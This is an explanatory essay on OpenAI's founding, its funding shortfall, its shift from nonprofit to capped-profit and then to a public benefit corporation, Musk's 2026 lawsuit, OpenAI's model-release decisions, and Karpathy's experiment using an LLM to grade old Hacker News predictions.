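In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. So rivalry with the big technology companies was part of the plan from the start. Musk felt this rivalry too. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a February 2016 email in which he guessed that the chance of Google's DeepMind creating a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10 percent, though perhaps not above 50.

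Altman wanted Musk's backing when he wrote the May email. Musk later accused him in a lawsuit of having "feigned altruism" to get it, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The email can't show whether that is true, since Altman could have sent it whether or not he was sincere.

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Altman sent Musk a plan for what he then called "YC AI". It would be a nonprofit registered in Delaware, with Altman, Musk and Sutskever on its board and two outsiders to be added later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would mention this rule. The announcement did not include such a rule. Altman had evidently thought about dangerous releases before the launch, but the email does not establish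 that the bylaw was adopted.

Musk replied within the hour. He wanted the group to be independent of Y Combinator but supported by it, and he thought paying people a nonprofit salary along with YC stock would muddy their incentives. He wrote that it was "probably better" to have a standard C corp (an American company with shareholders) and a parallel nonprofit.

OpenAI presents this as evidence that Musk questioned the nonprofit from the beginning. He did, but only in two sentences of a short email, and he then publicly backed and funded the nonprofit. According to Brockman, Musk said in July 2017 that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might no longer be.

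### How much of the billion arrived

Brockman and Altman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested announcing $1 billion. He added that he would cover whatever others didn't provide. If he meant that literally, the $1 billion pledge depended largely on his promise.

In March 2024, OpenAI reported that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. These sums add up to about $135 million, or roughly 13 to 14 percent of the pledge, but the total is imprecise because the first figure is an upper limit and the second a lower limit. Without a list of each donor's pledge, these totals can't show who fell short or by how much.

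In his complaint, Musk put his gifts at more than $44 million in cash over the first five years, while the summaries in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* mostly use $38 million. The lower figure would reduce the share of the pledge to just under 13 percent.

Less than half of that money seems to have arrived in the first two years. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes from a November 2017 conversation about fundraising, in which Musk complained that he hadn't expected to provide 70 percent of the cash and that "all these names on the website" hadn't contributed. If he was right about the 70 percent, and had given at most $45 million, the total by then was no more than about $64 million. Musk was arguing that nobody could raise large sums for a nonprofit, so he had a reason to make the other donors look bad. He had also withheld his own funding during that autumn's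 negotiations, and Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and running costs.

The founders had expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion pledged in the first few years, and at first that looked sensible. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that top people produced them, and that large computer clusters were useful but less important. A LessWrong commenter had argued much the same two months earlier.

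By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about how much computing power a lab needed. Until recently, he explained, a big cluster had let a lab run more experiments at once, but not larger ones. A university could therefore compete with Google, whose only advantage was running more experiments. Then several groups found ways to use hundreds of processors on one experiment, which could now be a hundred times larger and still finish in about the same time. Sutskever thought that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

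In July 2017 he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated up to $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He also wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, and that OpenAI had reason to believe it could build human-level AI with less than $10 billion in hardware.

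Brockman's notes from that November give $150 million as the most OpenAI would need for 2018. By the rough total above, that is more than donors have ever given the nonprofit. The full $1 billion would have covered such a year six times over, so the shortfall mattered, though even the full amount wouldn't have paid for the $10 billion plan.

### From nonprofit to company

Once the founders believed they needed billions, they began to discuss forming a company. On 21 July 2017 Brockman sent Musk a three-step path for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit research and hardware business from 2018, and then a government project, marked "when: ??". Three weeks later OpenAI's program beat top human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

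On 15 September Musk registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The founders often called this form a "B-corp". The talks broke down over control. OpenAI wrote that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive, and that the others refused because they believed no one person should have that much power over the technology. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and when they refused that too, he resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

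Both sides have quoted the documents selectively. Musk's lawyers quoted notes from a September 2017 call to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". The fuller notes have him asking how to move from a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something", which changes the meaning considerably. When OpenAI quoted Sutskever in 2024, it cut his remark that openness helped with recruitment.

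Brockman's November notes are harder for OpenAI to explain. He wrote that he and Sutskever couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were running a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers read the notes as a private admission that the others were hiding their plans.

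OpenAI responds that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms for staying. Musk wanted the two men to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats and promise not to leave for a time. They thought agreeing and then starting a company would be deceptive, so they never agreed. They had also told Musk and his staff that they preferred a B-corp.

The notes fit this explanation fairly well, except for one line in which Brockman expected Musk's story to be, "correctly", that they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. The documents show that Musk had no objection in principle to a for-profit OpenAI in 2017. But he had agreed to one that he would run, and that doesn't mean he agreed to one run by the people who had turned him down.

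For a few months OpenAI tried to raise the money in other ways. In January 2018 Musk endorsed selling a new digital currency to the public to raise $10 billion, but withdrew his support by the end of the month. In December 2018 he told the others that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. This unusual compromise gave investors a reason to put in money that donors wouldn't give, while keeping the original nonprofit in control of the company, at least on paper.

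The caps lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft 27 percent. The foundation now holds 22.5 percent, but it still controls the company because it appoints the board.

In January 2026 OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what donors had given. By that measure, the change in structure was very good for the charity. It also left most of the company in the hands of investors and employees who expect a profit. The 2015 announcement had offered freedom from that expectation as the reason OpenAI could be trusted.

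### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in California state court in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court that August. He argued that OpenAI had taken his donations by promising to remain a nonprofit and had then used them to build a business. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, claiming that he was trying to slow down a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had started in 2023. Twelve former employees filed a brief that month saying that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

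Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to stop the restructuring while the case was pending, but also refused to dismiss the case. In January 2026 she said there was "plenty of evidence" for a jury to consider on the claim that OpenAI had misled Musk. Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that any award go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him, and that Altman be removed from his post. OpenAI complained that such a late change meant there was "no case left to try".

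The outcome of the trial depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the profit caps, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

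On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously with OpenAI. Their verdict was only advisory, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the case. The jury rejected the claim against Microsoft for the same reason.

The court ruled that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promise. Musk overstated what this meant. "The only question is WHEN they did it", he wrote of what he called the theft of a charity, in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The ruling left open whether he would have won had he sued in time.

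Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date his time to sue ran out was a question of fact. Appeals courts are much more willing to correct a judge's reading of the law than a factual finding supported by substantial evidence.

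### What OpenAI released

OpenAI first held back a language model in February 2019, a month before it announced the capped-profit company. The model, GPT-2, could continue almost any passage of text a user gave it. OpenAI published a paper and a small version but withheld the full one, saying people might use it to produce spam or fake news in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November.

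This was close to what Sutskever had proposed in his 2016 email, though it came long before human-level AI. The staged release let OpenAI watch for misuse before going further, and it could stop at any stage. OpenAI didn't offer GPT-3 for download when it released the model in 2020. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and paid for the replies.

In October 2022 Altman wrote an email about releasing a model partly to discourage rivals. A free model can do that because a newcomer will struggle to find customers or investors for something that people can already download. In 2015 he had told Levy that sharing AI would keep any one group from having too much power. A release can serve both purposes, but they conflict when the rival is a small group that wants to publish its own models.

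OpenAI argued in 2024 that it was serving its mission by making its tools widely available, including a free version used by hundreds of millions of people. It cited Albania, which was using the tools to speed up its entry into the European Union, and Digital Green, which had used them to cut the cost of advising Kenyan farmers. These are real benefits, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can also refuse dangerous requests. But users of such a service depend on the company, which can change or withdraw the model, whereas Altman's answer about Dr. Evil had assumed that many people would have AI of their own.

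In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models since GPT-2 that anyone could download. It used the Apache license, one of the two that a LessWrong member had guessed in 2015. OpenAI published the models' weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, but not the training data, and it did not release the weights of its most capable models.

### A machine grades the thread

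In December 2025 Karpathy tried to measure how well Hacker News had foreseen these developments. He got the idea from a joke on the forum, a front page from ten years in the future generated with Google's Gemini 3. Someone replied with a link to the real front page from ten years in the past. Karpathy began judging the old comments himself, then pasted one thread into ChatGPT and preferred its analysis to his own.

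He built the rest in about three hours, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 writing the code. The program sent each story and its comments to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with the same instructions, which were to summarize the discussion, briefly research what happened afterwards, and name the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments. The model then gave individual users letter grades and scored the thread from 0 to 10 for interest. The month's 930 requests took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents a thread.

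Karpathy told the model to give high interest scores to discussions that were "prominent, notable, or interesting in retrospect". A thread about the founding of the company behind ChatGPT would score well almost regardless of what its commenters had written, so a high score would be little evidence of their foresight.

The letter grades are closer to a measure of foresight, but some users who received them doubted them. The user tptacek, one of the highest ranked, pointed to a discussion with an A+ for prediction where he had written only one comment, about a sentence long. Another user had tried for years not to make predictions and was surprised to be on the list. A third noticed that nobody had defined accuracy, so a prediction like "the sun will rise tomorrow" might earn a top grade.

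Karpathy did not check the grades against those of human judges. He used the same model to research what had happened and to grade the commenters' foresight, so a mistake in the research would carry over into the grades. He also had a conflict of interest in this thread, because he was one of OpenAI's founders and used an OpenAI model to grade comments about whether those founders deserved trust. Nothing suggests that he or the model was biased toward the company, but readers cannot easily rule it out.

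Some comments would be hard for anyone to grade. Whether a commenter was right in 2015 to call the project a power grab depends on how one reads Brockman's notes and the change to a for-profit company. GPT-5.1 graded the comments a month before Gonzalez Rogers sent that dispute to trial, and the jury decided the case without resolving that dispute.
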